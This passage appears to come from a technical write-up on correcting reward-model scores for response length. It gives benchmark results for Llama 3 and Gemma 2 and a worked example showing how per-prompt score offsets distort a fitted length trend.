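| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 41.82 | 49.98 | 51.37 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 41.00 | 48.41 | 50.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 62.79 | 67.46 | 69.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 63.21 | 66.28 | 70.45 |

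Correcting for length by either method produced most of the gain, and regression added 1.4 to 4.2 points over the fixed penalty. A length-adjusted win rate favours any method that discourages padding, but the average on eight other benchmarks also rose by 0.9 to 3.0 points compared with using the original scores.

All three tests compare responses to the same prompt, so they don't show whether the correction helps a developer compare prompts. The correction removes only the part of the offset that length predicts. In the worked example, a straight line fitted to all twelve scores rises by 0.63 points per 100 words. Subtracting this trend lowers the longest letter's score by about 1.5 points relative to the second-longest prompt's average response, so the best poem takes the letter's place. The three short arithmetic answers remain at the top.

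Prompt offsets can also distort the trend, because the method fits it to scores pooled across prompts. Suppose the reward model scored every arithmetic answer 3 points lower. It would still predict the same preferences, but the trend would now rise by 1.32 points per 100 words, because these short answers would no longer score so high. That would reverse the order of the two best letters, which differ by 0.6 points and 60 words. After correction, the longer letter is ahead by 0.22 points with the original slope but behind by 0.19 with the new one.

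A developer can prevent this by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the line. The slope in the example is then 2.0 points per 100 words, whatever the offsets are. That slope may still reflect real quality, since a 140-word letter may be too short. Only evidence from outside the reward model can show whether it does.
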